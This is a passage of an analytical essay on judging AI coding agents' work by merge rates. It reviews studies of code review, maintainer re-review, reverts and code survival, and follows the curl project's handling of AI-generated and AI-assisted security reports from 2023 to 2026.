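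*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments that measured decisions about code. The researchers asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision, of the kind that GitHub users can accept with one click. They varied the complexity of the code and whether the label named a human or an AI as the author. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, the label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

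This suggests that difficult code raises f regardless of who reviewers think wrote it. If agents tend to write more complicated code than people do, reviewers could merge more of the agents' faulty changes even if they trust agents no more than colleagues. Someone looking only at the merges might mistake this for automation bias.

The evidence on AI labels is mixed, but none of these experiments found that a label made people more willing to accept faulty code. The Microsoft experiment by Butler and colleagues also found no detectable effect of an AI label, though it measured ratings of the author instead. Because label experiments test only how reviewers respond when they believe AI wrote the code, they can't measure the effect of polish, which could mislead a reviewer who doesn't know where the code came from.

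### When an AI review directs attention

The clearest sign of something like an omission error comes from an older experiment on AI-written reviews, not AI-written code. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano and colleagues (2024) gave some of 29 professional developers an AI-generated review as a starting point. According to *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026), these developers concentrated on the places the review mentioned and overlooked problems elsewhere.

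In the experiment, as *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises it, developers with an AI review found more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones. The review changed where they looked, but it didn't save them time or make them more confident. Crupi and colleagues call the AI review "counterproductive", which seems a little strong, since finding no more high-severity problems is different from finding fewer.

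The harm from this narrowing of attention depends on what the AI review leaves out. Crupi and colleagues compared human reviewers' comments on 179 pull requests with ChatGPT-4 Turbo's reviews of the same code. The model's reviews included only about 10% of the problems the human reviewers had raised, although about 40% of its additional comments in a checked sample were meaningful. A maintainer who looked only at the code the model commented on could have missed most of the problems their colleagues would have raised. Newer models may well leave out less, in which case following them would do less harm.

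Developers don't seem to follow AI reviewers' advice uncritically. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found that developers in 300 GitHub projects adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. This is some evidence against widespread errors of commission. But many of the ignored suggestions may have been easy to dismiss, and overall adoption rates don't show how often developers adopt wrong suggestions, which is what matters for bias.

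### Longer discussions of agents' code

People often cite the same study as evidence that humans review AI-generated code more thoroughly. Zhong and colleagues collected 278,790 review conversations from 2022 to November 2025, each attached to a particular block of changed code. Conversations that a person started about an agent's code averaged 11.8% more comments than those about human-written code, which averaged 1.76. The difference is about one extra comment in every five conversations.

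Only 6,519 of the conversations (2.3%) were human reviews of agents' code. The researchers also used the account that opened the pull request to decide whether a human or an agent wrote the code. Codex, Claude Code and Cursor post under a developer's name, so much of their work would have counted as human-written.

The extra comments include the agents' own replies, which don't show that anyone scrutinized the code. In one 16-turn conversation in the Agoric project, a reviewer asked for part of a change to go into a separate pull request. The agent said it would create one, but when the reviewer asked where it was, the agent replied that it couldn't create pull requests. Much of that discussion was about what the agent could do. Duma and colleagues sorted human comments on agents' pull requests and found that over a quarter were instructions to an AI tool.

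Human reviewers also asked for clarification less often when reviewing agents' code. Questions about the code's purpose or design made up 17% of their opening comments, compared with 31% for human-written code. Perhaps agents' changes were simpler, or reviewers didn't expect an agent to give a useful answer. If practitioners are right that agents often submit code without explaining the reasons for it, fewer questions could leave more of those reasons unknown.

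The study also includes only changes that somebody commented on, so it can't detect a bias toward silent approval. If a reviewer approves nine agent-authored changes without comment and argues at length over the tenth, only the tenth appears in the data. The longer discussions do show that some people engage persistently with agents' code, which counts against the idea that they approve everything an agent sends. It is still unclear how common silent approval is.

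### How far the bias has been shown

*3100 Opinions* cites *Habituation at the Gate*, a study by Yu and colleagues, as finding that the same reviewers approved more of agents' changes over time and commented less. *3100 Opinions* also reports a fall in unreviewed merges. Both findings could be true, despite the apparent conflict, if more changes are reviewed but reviews become less thorough.

We would expect automation bias to raise approval rates, but we would also expect them to rise if the agents improved or if reviewers learned which tasks a particular agent does well. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to check whether reviewers were merging a larger share of the faulty changes, and approval records don't contain that information.

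A bias toward approving agents' diffs is therefore plausible but not established. The best evidence for automation bias comes from people using decision aids in other settings. A pilot relying on a warning light has a different job from a reviewer, who looks for faults and can run the code. The experiment with 29 developers is closer to code review of agents' work, but the machine there advised the reviewer. For changes written by agents, the evidence of such a bias comes mostly from practitioners' accounts, while the label experiments and the survey suggest more suspicion than deference.

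The evidence better supports the narrower claim that people approve faulty code when it is hard to judge, whoever wrote it. Such approvals are enough to make a merge rate misleading.

An experiment could settle much of the rest by giving reviewers the same faulty changes with a human or AI label and in a polished or plain version. It would also need acceptable changes, because reviewers who rejected everything would otherwise look careful. It would take about 770 independent decisions on faulty changes, split equally between two groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in f from 40% to 50% at the usual 5% significance threshold.

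## Comparing merges with careful re-review and later outcomes

To check whether reviewers were right to merge a change, someone can ask another reviewer to judge it more carefully, run the code, or wait to see whether it causes trouble. None of these checks is conclusive, since careful reviewers disagree and a fault can go unnoticed for years.

### METR's study with maintainers

In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of whether maintainers would merge AI-generated changes that had passed automated tests. The changes were solutions to tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests AI models on 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests written by GPT-5 and four Claude models, from Claude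 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

METR put each patch in a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue arose. It didn't tell the maintainers who had written the patch, although they may sometimes have guessed. The maintainers either accepted the patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable. They couldn't see the project's usual automated checks, but METR told them the patches had passed tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

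On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automated test score (standard error 2.7), after a correction for disagreement among maintainers. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer was from pytest, so its larger gap may reflect one person's standards.

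These figures count every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have refused. That seems reasonable, because METR also had maintainers review a few failing patches, covering 27 issues, and found that valid work had failed the tests on only one issue.

The maintainers reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR corrected for this by dividing the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. Without this correction, the average gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate is 34.9 percentage points.

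The correction is the merge formula with s = 0.68 and f = 0. It assumes that all 47 human patches were acceptable and that the maintainers never accepted a faulty one. If they had accepted 10% of faulty patches, a raw rate of 34% would imply that 41% of patches were acceptable, not 50%. The 68% is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, so the adjusted rate in the same example could be from 42% to 62%. METR's published intervals leave out this uncertainty.

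The human patches are also a small test of real merge decisions, and the maintainers disagreed with about a third of them. The disputed merges weren't necessarily mistakes, because the maintainers rated the human patches, on average, as about 90% of the way to being mergeable. Many of the disagreements probably concerned finishing touches. METR repeated the comparison with a looser standard, counting patches more than 80% of the way to mergeable as successes, and found a similar gap between the agents' test scores and the maintainers' judgments.

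The maintainers refused some of the agents' patches because they didn't solve the problem, and others because they broke other code or were poorly written (for example, too verbose or at odds with the project's conventions). The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. They accepted Claude Opus 4's patches only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of Opus 4's failures were only about code quality. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that half of the test-passing patches didn't work.

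The decisions were hypothetical, so nobody had to maintain the code. Each agent also had only one attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a change after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and doesn't claim that the agents couldn't produce mergeable work.

The study also doesn't give an acceptance rate for current agents, because its newest model dates from September 2025. We can't extrapolate one from its trend either. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score (standard error 5.5), but the difference fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1) when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

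The study is still strong evidence that passing tests can't replace review. Tests were also weak evidence for the performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied. In most of the merged fixes, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't confirm a speedup. But re-running code has its own problems. More than half of the rejected fixes failed when the researchers had an AI agent re-run them, but most of these failures appeared only on workloads that the agent had built.

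### Merges and reverts at one company

Studying later outcomes avoids the problem of hypothetical decisions. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at the company that had asked its engineers to double their merged pull requests. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

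The merge rate gradually fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, but the unmerged share rose by two-thirds, from 9% to 15%. AI-authored pull requests merged at about the same rate as others after adjusting for the author, the month and the size of the change.

He and colleagues estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, developers opened 1.8 times as many pull requests as before but 1.4 times as many reverts, so reverts didn't rise as a share of pull requests. The researchers counted reverts without tracking which changes they undid, so this doesn't establish that AI-authored changes were reverted less often.

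Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week of merging an AI-authored change than after merging other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. The two increases were not significantly different (p = 0.78), which suggests that the authors were just busier. This check misses fixes by colleagues, and some of the fixes it counts may have been unrelated to the earlier change.

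### Whether flat reverts mean sound review

The revert share stayed flat, which is some evidence that the company's reviewers weren't letting many more faults through. The share of pull requests with a human comment had roughly halved, and if those comments had been preventing many serious failures, we'd expect more reverts. Automated review may have made up for some of the lost human attention, since its coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

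The main objection to using revert rates to measure faulty merges is that somebody has to notice a fault before they can revert it. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes, 50 of them faulty, and later notices and reverts 40% of the faulty ones. That makes 20 reverts, or 2% of merges. If it then merges 2,000 changes, 200 of them faulty, but notices and reverts only 20% of the faulty ones, it makes 40 reverts, which is still 2%. The faulty share has doubled from 5% to 10% without changing the revert rate.

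The two changes would be unlikely to cancel out so exactly by chance, but they could have a common cause. Developers who are too busy to review code carefully may also be slower to investigate strange behaviour later. Developers can also fix a fault without reverting the change, and they may be more inclined to do so when an agent can write the fix in minutes.

Reverts are most useful for finding faults that cause obvious failures soon after merging. A change that crashes the login page will probably be reverted within hours. The hypothetical retry change, which ignored users who had turned retries off, might remain until a customer complained about being charged twice.

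### What happens to merged lines

Bug fixes and other edits can reveal problems that never lead to a revert. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed lines of code in 182 repositories for about a year and recorded when somebody changed or deleted them. Overall, agents' lines were changed or deleted at an 11% higher rate than human lines, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 15% lower to 45% higher).

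The difference was clearer for bug fixes, which changed agents' lines at a 51% higher rate than human lines. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. The estimated revert rate was also higher for agents, by 42%, but reverts were so rare that the data are compatible with anything from 43% lower to about 3.5 times as high. A team could therefore see no clear difference in reverts even if its agents' code needed more bug fixes.

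Xia and Miller also ran a security scanner, which can flag a fault before anyone has noticed it. Agents' changes introduced 14% more warnings per line of source code than humans' changes, and 51% more high-severity warnings. Some of the warnings may be false alarms, and the scanner detects only the kinds of weakness its rules describe.

Weak review may be part of the explanation. Agents' lines changed about 6% faster relative to human ones for every additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review. This fits the idea that more faults get through when reviewers' attention is scarce, but the evidence is weak. The result was only just statistically significant, and it covers changes made for any reason, not just bug fixes. Together, the six project characteristics in the model explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

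These results also depend on how researchers measure survival. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 88 ways. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code. Devin's code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses across repositories when the researchers treated every line as independent. But one commit can change hundreds of lines. When the researchers allowed for lines in the same repository changing together, only 3 of the 22 analyses still showed a difference, about as many as when they randomly shuffled the authorship labels.

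The reasons for changes are hard to classify too. Rahman and colleagues compared automated labels with 618 human labels. Language models' labels agreed with people's about as well as two people's labels agreed with each other, while keyword rules did much worse. Xia and Miller used rules first and a language model for unclear cases. When Rahman and colleagues repeated that design on their own data, whether agents' code appeared to need more bug fixes depended on which classifier they used.

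Follow-up pull requests provide another measure. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites a finding that 3.68% of agents' pull requests had a follow-up fix within 30 days, a higher share than for humans' pull requests. Such fixes are better evidence of faults than whether code survives, since code may last for years only because nobody uses the feature, and good code may soon change because users want more from it.

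### From merged code to releases and users

Merged code can work and still be of little use to anyone. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how much AI tools increased output at different stages of software development. They used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when undetected AI use was probably less common.

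Autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together increased commits by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases (packaged versions for users) by only 30%. Interactive agents alone increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to the work people still do between writing code and releasing it, including review. That is plausible, but a count of releases doesn't measure how much each one contains. If a project merges twice as many changes and still publishes monthly, its releases get bigger. The release estimates also exclude autonomous agents, which can't publish releases themselves, and developers who had published no releases in the weeks before adopting a tool.

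Demirer and colleagues also examined app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months didn't rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps were roughly stable, and downloads of new Chrome extensions continued an earlier decline.

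Perhaps many of the new apps were poor, or people couldn't find them among all the others. The data can't distinguish these explanations, so they don't show that reviewers merged faulty code. They are better evidence that a rise in merged pull requests doesn't mean an equal rise in useful software.

### Testing reviewers with known patches

A team can test how well its reviewers separate good changes from faulty ones by giving them patches of known quality. The good patches could be old changes that have worked for a year and that two careful reviewers have checked again. The faulty ones could be changes that caused a known bug, or good patches with a fault added and a test that demonstrates the fault.

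Reviewers should agree to take part, and the team should use a separate copy of the project so that no faulty patch can reach users. The team should also hide who wrote each patch, shuffle the patches, and leave out any that the reviewers might remember. Reviewers then decide whether to merge each one. The share of good patches they accept estimates s, and the share of faulty patches they accept estimates f. METR's human patches provided something like an estimate of s, but the study had no known faulty patches from which to estimate f.

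Suppose reviewers accept 90 of 100 good patches and 30 of 100 faulty ones, so s is 0.90 and f is 0.30. If the same team has merged 78% of an agent's 400 closed pull requests, the merge formula gives

q = (0.78 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.80

The estimated acceptable share is 80%, and about 7.7% of the merged changes are faulty. All three inputs have sampling error. The standard error is 3 percentage points for s, 4.6 for f and 2.1 for the merge rate. Combining them gives a standard error for q of

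√(0.021² + 0.80² × 0.030² + 0.20² × 0.046²) / 0.60 ≈ 0.055

The 95% confidence interval for the acceptable share therefore runs from about 69% to 91%. With only 20 patches of each kind and the same acceptance rates, it would run from about 60% to 100%, which is too wide to be much use. But the larger test takes 100 hours of reviewing, with 200 reviews of 30 minutes each. The interval would also be wider if a few reviewers made most of the decisions, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

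Reviewers who know they are being tested may read more carefully than they do in ordinary work, which would make the estimate of f too low. They may also be more alert when half of the patches are faulty than when faults are rare. The planted faults need to resemble the agent's real ones, because f depends on the kind of fault.

A team could instead have careful reviewers re-examine a random sample of the agent's changes without knowing which were merged. Suppose they find that 8% of merged changes were faulty and 36% of rejected ones were acceptable. With a merge rate of 78%, the share of acceptable changes is 0.78 × 0.92 + 0.22 × 0.36, or about 80%. This method uses the agent's real changes and needs no estimate of s or f, but it relies on the second reviewers being right.

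### Figures to report beside a merge rate

Most teams won't run such a test every month, but they can report other figures that make a merge rate easier to interpret.

| Figure | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Pull requests merged, closed without merging and still open | Makes the denominator clear |
| Merge rates by task type and project | Helps reveal whether an agent had easier work or more lenient reviewers |
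| Share of merges with no review by another person | Indicates how often the merge rate reflects no recorded independent judgment |
| Human comments per thousand changed lines | Gives a rough indication of how much attention reviewers paid |
| Share of merges that reviewers repaired first | Helps separate the agent's work from the reviewers' |
| Reverts and bug fixes within 30, 90 and 180 days, for agents' and human changes | Reveals faults that somebody noticed |
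| Results of blind re-review of merged and rejected changes | Estimates mistakes in both directions |
| Estimates of s and f, with confidence intervals | Allows a correction of the merge rate |

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counts a pull request as reviewed only if a person other than the author has left a formal review. Across 224 organisations, the review rate was typically lower for AI-assisted pull requests than for others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people may have accounted for much of it. A team could report both the weighted and unweighted rates to distinguish a general decline in review from one developer merging hundreds of unreviewed changes.

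In the same analysis, human comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-assisted and other pull requests. Reviewers may have been paying less attention, but the figure would also fall if they wrote the same number of comments on longer changes. Reporting the typical size of a change would help distinguish between these explanations.

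## What happened at curl

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. Daniel Stenberg has led it for almost thirty years, and he often publishes how many security reports the project gets and how the team judged them. His posts make it possible to follow one small team of reviewers through several years in which AI changed what people sent them.

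The posts are about vulnerability reports, not pull requests. Someone who thinks they have found a security flaw in curl reports it to the project's security team, usually through HackerOne, a website for sending such reports privately. The team can confirm a vulnerability, treat the report as an ordinary bug, or close it because there is nothing to fix. Each confirmed vulnerability gets a public advisory and a CVE number, the standard identifier for a known flaw.

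Like a merge rate, the confirmation rate (the share of reported vulnerabilities that the team judges to be real) depends on both the submissions and the people judging them. But a report of an ordinary bug lowers the confirmation rate even if it leads to a useful fix. The team is also less likely to accept a vulnerability report carelessly than a pull request, because it has to write an advisory for every vulnerability it confirms.

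### False reports, 2023 to 2025

In April 2019, curl started a bug bounty, which paid people who reported real vulnerabilities. By January 2024 it had received 415 reports, according to Stenberg's *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*. The team had confirmed 64 of them (15.4%) and classed another 77 (18.6%) as ordinary bugs or similar. The remaining 66% were no use, but Stenberg wrote that such reports had rarely wasted much time because they were easy to spot.

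Reports written with AI took longer to dismiss. On 28 December 2023, a HackerOne user reported a buffer overflow (a fault in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory) in curl's code for WebSocket connections. The report was in good English and proposed a fix, and the sender had a decent reputation on the site. Stenberg sent a standard reply saying the team would investigate, and nineteen minutes later he had read the code three times without finding the overflow. He asked where it was, received several made-up answers, and closed the report that afternoon. He suspected a language model had written the answers too.

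The confirmation rate changed little at first. In April 2025, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2025), wrote that the bounty had received 520 reports in six years. Of these, 78 were vulnerabilities, 104 were ordinary bugs and 11 were AI slop, the maintainers' term for low-quality AI-generated submissions. Subtracting the January 2024 figures leaves 105 reports in about sixteen months, of which the team confirmed 14 (13.3%) as vulnerabilities.

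By July the rate was much lower, at about 5% for the year so far, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025). curl was receiving about two reports a week, and about 20% of them were AI slop. At that volume, 5% is only about three vulnerabilities, so luck may explain some of the fall. The reports Stenberg labelled as AI slop can't explain much of it, because leaving them out only raises the rate to about 6%. He also complained of "human slop", reports that were just as bad but had no clear signs of AI, although he often suspected it.

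Three or four of the security team's seven members worked on each report, and each member spent between half an hour and three hours on it. Stenberg had counted eight reports in the previous week. If the members shared them equally, each handled about four, which would take at least two hours. Stenberg worked on curl full time, but he wrote that some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for the whole project.

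### Why questions, bans and ridicule failed

In May 2025, curl began asking people who submitted reports whether they had used AI. The team had to trust the answers, and a "yes" didn't show that a report was bad. Stenberg had already acknowledged in 2024 that people reasonably used AI to translate or improve their English. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (2026) quotes a Swedish news site as saying that he also knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes. By spring 2026, nearly everyone used AI, so the question could no longer help the team decide what to read first.

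Stenberg also threatened to ban anyone who submitted AI slop, but the reports kept coming, according to It's FOSS's *cURL Gets Rid of Its Bug Bounty Program Over AI Slop Overrun* (2026). HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project closes their report as not applicable, which may worry an established researcher. But someone with a new account has no reputation to lose and can easily open another. Stenberg called banning such users "a rather toothless threat". A ban also comes after the team has read the report, so it saves time only if the same person would have sent another.

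The curl project used public ridicule to try to deter people from submitting AI slop. Stenberg kept a public list, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, which had 21 entries by July 2025, and the project warned that it would "ban you and ridicule you in public" for wasting its time. In January 2026 he still defended ridicule as one of the better ways to get the message across, It's FOSS reported. But he had also written that many of these people seemed to believe they were helping. Someone who trusts what a chatbot has told them won't expect ridicule, and probably hasn't read the list.

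We can't tell how many bad reports these measures prevented, but they didn't prevent enough. In his weekly email of 20 December 2025, Stenberg counted twelve HackerOne reports in a week. Several were slop, and none were confirmed.

### The end of the bounty

In his July post, Stenberg had considered charging a fee, refundable if the report was good. He thought it would slow the flood of reports, but it seemed hostile for a project that wanted to be open to everyone, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect the money. The other option was to stop paying for vulnerabilities.

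By then the bounty had paid out over $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities, or about $1,100 each. At a 5% confirmation rate, a report would have earned its sender about $55 on average. Someone who pasted curl's code into a chatbot probably had a much smaller chance of finding a real vulnerability, but trying took only a few minutes, while the team spent at least an hour and a half on each report.

curl received seven reports in sixteen hours at the start of the week of 12 January 2026. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 16 January, some were real bugs but none was a vulnerability, and the project had already received twenty reports that year. Later that month, he confirmed in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the bounty would stop on 31 January. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026), the project blamed the bounty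 for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems.

At the same time, curl left HackerOne and began taking reports through GitHub. Fewer reports arrived, but in his weekly email of 12 February 2026, Stenberg already mentioned slop in the new inbox. He wasn't sure whether the drop came from ending the payments or from the move, which people might not have noticed yet.

GitHub also turned out to be a poor place to handle the reports. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg listed fifteen complaints. GitHub sent the full text of each private report by email, which could leak an unfixed flaw. The team couldn't discuss a report without its sender seeing the comments. It also couldn't publish invalid reports or label any as slop for its statistics. The lack of a label matters when comparing confirmation rates, because a project can't easily publish figures for categories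 its tools don't let it record. Stenberg's posts give no confirmation rate for February.

curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, without the bounty.

### Better reports and more work

Stenberg had wondered whether going back to HackerOne would bring the slop back, but in April he wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem. The confirmation rate had recovered to 15–16%, and a much larger share of the other reports described real bugs. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, or one every 20 hours on average according to his weekly email of 18 April 2026.

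The table combines the figures from his posts. The weekly rates for the first two periods are calculated from his totals, and the 43% is an average for 2026 that he gave in November.

| Period | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to January 2024, with bounty | about 1.7 a week | 15.4% | 18.6% |
| January 2024 to April 2025, with bounty | about 1.5 a week | 13.3% | 25.7% |
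| January to early July 2025, with bounty | about 2 a week | about 5% | not given |
| One week in December 2025, with bounty | 12 | none | not given |
| February 2026, GitHub, no bounty | fewer, no count | not given | not given |
| March and April 2026, HackerOne, no bounty | about 8 a week | 15–16% | about 43% |

Between the first and last periods, reports came to arrive almost five times as often, and the share that was neither a vulnerability nor a bug fell from 66% to roughly 40%. The confirmation rate changed little and did not reflect this improvement, because it counts useful bug reports and made-up reports equally as failures.

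The team's work grew because it received more reports and more of them required follow-up work. In the first half of 2025, it received two reports a week and confirmed 5% as vulnerabilities, or about one every ten weeks. In spring 2026, it received eight a week and confirmed 15–16%, or more than one vulnerability a week, plus three or four ordinary bugs. A false report needs no more work once the team closes it, but for each confirmed vulnerability, someone has to write the fix, work out which version of curl introduced the flaw, write the advisory and keep the person who found it informed.

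In *The pressure*, published in May 2026, Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. He normally worked about 50 hours a week on curl, and was now working more than he ever had. He spent nearly all of his days on security reports, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. The team had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, a project record, with half the release cycle still to go. By 12 June the count had reached eighteen, according to that week's email.

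The methods curl had tried against false reports were of little use for handling accurate ones. A project can ban people who invent flaws, or make junk reports less profitable, without harming its users. But if it turns away accurate reports, the flaws stay in the software, and other people with the same AI tools can find them. Some opponents of AI told Stenberg to ignore the slop. He answered in a later post that the reports were now mostly accurate, and that ignoring a real vulnerability because AI had found it would leave users exposed.

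By November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, according to Stenberg's *Actual curl rewrites in rust*. The bounty had taken more than six years to produce the same number, though the 2026 figure covers every confirmed vulnerability, including those from organised audits. Until September, the team had rated everything it found LOW or MEDIUM, the lower two of its four severity levels, so the extra work was largely fixing minor flaws.

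### What changed in spring 2026

Stenberg credits better AI tools. When someone asked on social media what he had changed, he replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed" (bagder, 2026). The best support for this is an informal poll in which maintainers from more than twenty-five other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend. People who had noticed a change were more likely to answer, but so many projects are unlikely to have changed their own rules in the same few weeks.

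But between the end of January and the beginning of March, curl stopped paying for reports and changed its reporting channel twice, so "we changed nothing" can't be right about the whole period. Ending the bounty may have driven away people who would send anything for a chance of money, which would have raised the average quality of reports even if the tools hadn't improved. It doesn't explain the volume well, though, since we'd expect fewer reports when nobody gets paid for them.

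The change of reporting channel looks like the least important one. Leaving HackerOne didn't stop the slop completely, since some still reached the GitHub inbox in February, and the slop didn't return when curl went back to HackerOne. But those few weeks on GitHub may have been enough for some people to give up on curl.

The tools don't fully explain the timing either, because some people had been finding real faults in curl with AI for months. In October 2025, the team finished reviewing 809 possible problems that AI scanners from two companies, ZeroPath and Aisle, had found. About 15% were real problems that the team fixed, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 17 October 2025. In December, while slop was still arriving, AI tools had found all three of the vulnerabilities then waiting for release, according to his email of 13 December 2025. Perhaps ordinary users got access to equally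 good tools in the spring, or perhaps more skilled researchers began using them. Stenberg's figures aren't enough to tell which, because they don't separate new reporters from experienced ones and people rarely mention which model they used.

Comparing curl with projects that kept paying bounties through the same HackerOne channel would help explain why its false reports disappeared that spring. If the other projects' false reports disappeared too, better tools or different users would be the likely cause, but if they continued, curl's decision to stop paying probably mattered.

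### A month without vulnerability reports

In June, Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that the project would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until the morning of 3 August and would ignore any sent by email. Customers with paid support contracts would still get help, and the public trackers for bugs and pull requests would stay open. The team also delayed its next release by two weeks to leave time for the backlog.

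The maintainers felt relieved within days, according to Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026). Some of them travelled, and others worked on code and documentation they had been neglecting. They could also review pull requests that had been waiting while vulnerability reports took up their time.

So the time that curl's maintainers had for pull requests had depended partly on how many vulnerability reports other people sent. A contributor whose change sat unread in June might have concluded that the maintainers didn't like it, when they were too busy with security reports. Stenberg doesn't say how many pull requests the team reviewed or merged in July, so we can't tell whether the pause affected its merge rate. The queue of open pull requests got longer during the month, with the maintainers partly on holiday, and returned to normal afterwards.

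curl assigns its own CVE numbers, and the programme that oversees them told the team that its rules required a response to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. Stenberg went ahead with the pause despite the risk, and no such emergency arose. No new customers bought support contracts to get help during the pause, which he took as a sign that companies weren't worried, though it could also mean that few of them had heard about it. He acknowledged in August that it was too early to know whether attackers had found anything that the team would otherwise have fixed.

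Stenberg expected a flood of saved-up reports when the form reopened. At more than one a day, over thirty would have built up during the pause. The first report arrived within 30 minutes, but in his weekly email of 8 August 2026 he counted only seven by the end of that week, one of them a vulnerability. The following week was quiet too, apart from one AI slop report, whose sender the team banned. Some people may have lost interest or moved on to other projects. But reports had barely slowed at several other security teams Stenberg belonged to, which had taken no break.

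### Moving minor vulnerabilities into public view

The quiet didn't last. The release of 14 October fixed 22 vulnerabilities, which Stenberg (2026) had announced a week earlier in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. One was rated HIGH, curl's first of that severity since 2023. Later that month, Stenberg described all the key maintainers as overloaded and introduced a new rule as part of a "survival strategy".

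From 26 October 2026, people had to report LOW and MEDIUM vulnerabilities in curl's public issue tracker on GitHub. Only HIGH and CRITICAL ones would stay private on HackerOne. Anyone unsure of the severity could still ask there, but if the team judged the flaw minor, it would close the report and ask the person to resubmit it publicly. According to Stenberg, the team had quickly rated more than 90% of reports from the past few years below HIGH.

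On GitHub, a maintainer labels each report for assessment, and anyone can comment on whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. The team then marks it as LOW, MEDIUM or NONE. A report marked NONE becomes an ordinary bug. People can challenge the decision if they have a good argument.

The rule doesn't reduce the work each report needs, but Stenberg hoped more people would share it, particularly by checking the fixes. Whenever curl published a set of vulnerabilities, researchers used AI to search the fixes for omissions and similar mistakes nearby. An open process would let them do this before the release rather than after. However, it also lets attackers read about a flaw before users get the fixed version. Stenberg accepted this for minor flaws because he saw no way to avoid it.

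The rule also makes it harder to compare confirmation rates over time. If someone reports a LOW vulnerability on HackerOne, the team now closes the report as "informative", the label it had used for ordinary bugs, and may later confirm the vulnerability on GitHub. A researcher who used only HackerOne's records would see the confirmation rate drop sharply in late October, even if the reports were as good as before.

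### Forty-five claims from OSS Scanner

Shortly after the new rule began, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in an automated email on 5 November, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The email came from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that uses AI to search important open-source projects for security flaws. Max Dymond, a curl maintainer, had signed the project up at the end of October. The scanner rated one of the claimed vulnerabilities MEDIUM and 44 LOW. It also found 23 ordinary bugs, which the team had not yet examined when Stenberg wrote.

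He entered the 45 claims in the public tracker over several days so that his colleagues wouldn't have to face them all at once. The team reached these initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all rated LOW | 5 | 11.1% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80.0% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 6.7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2.2% |

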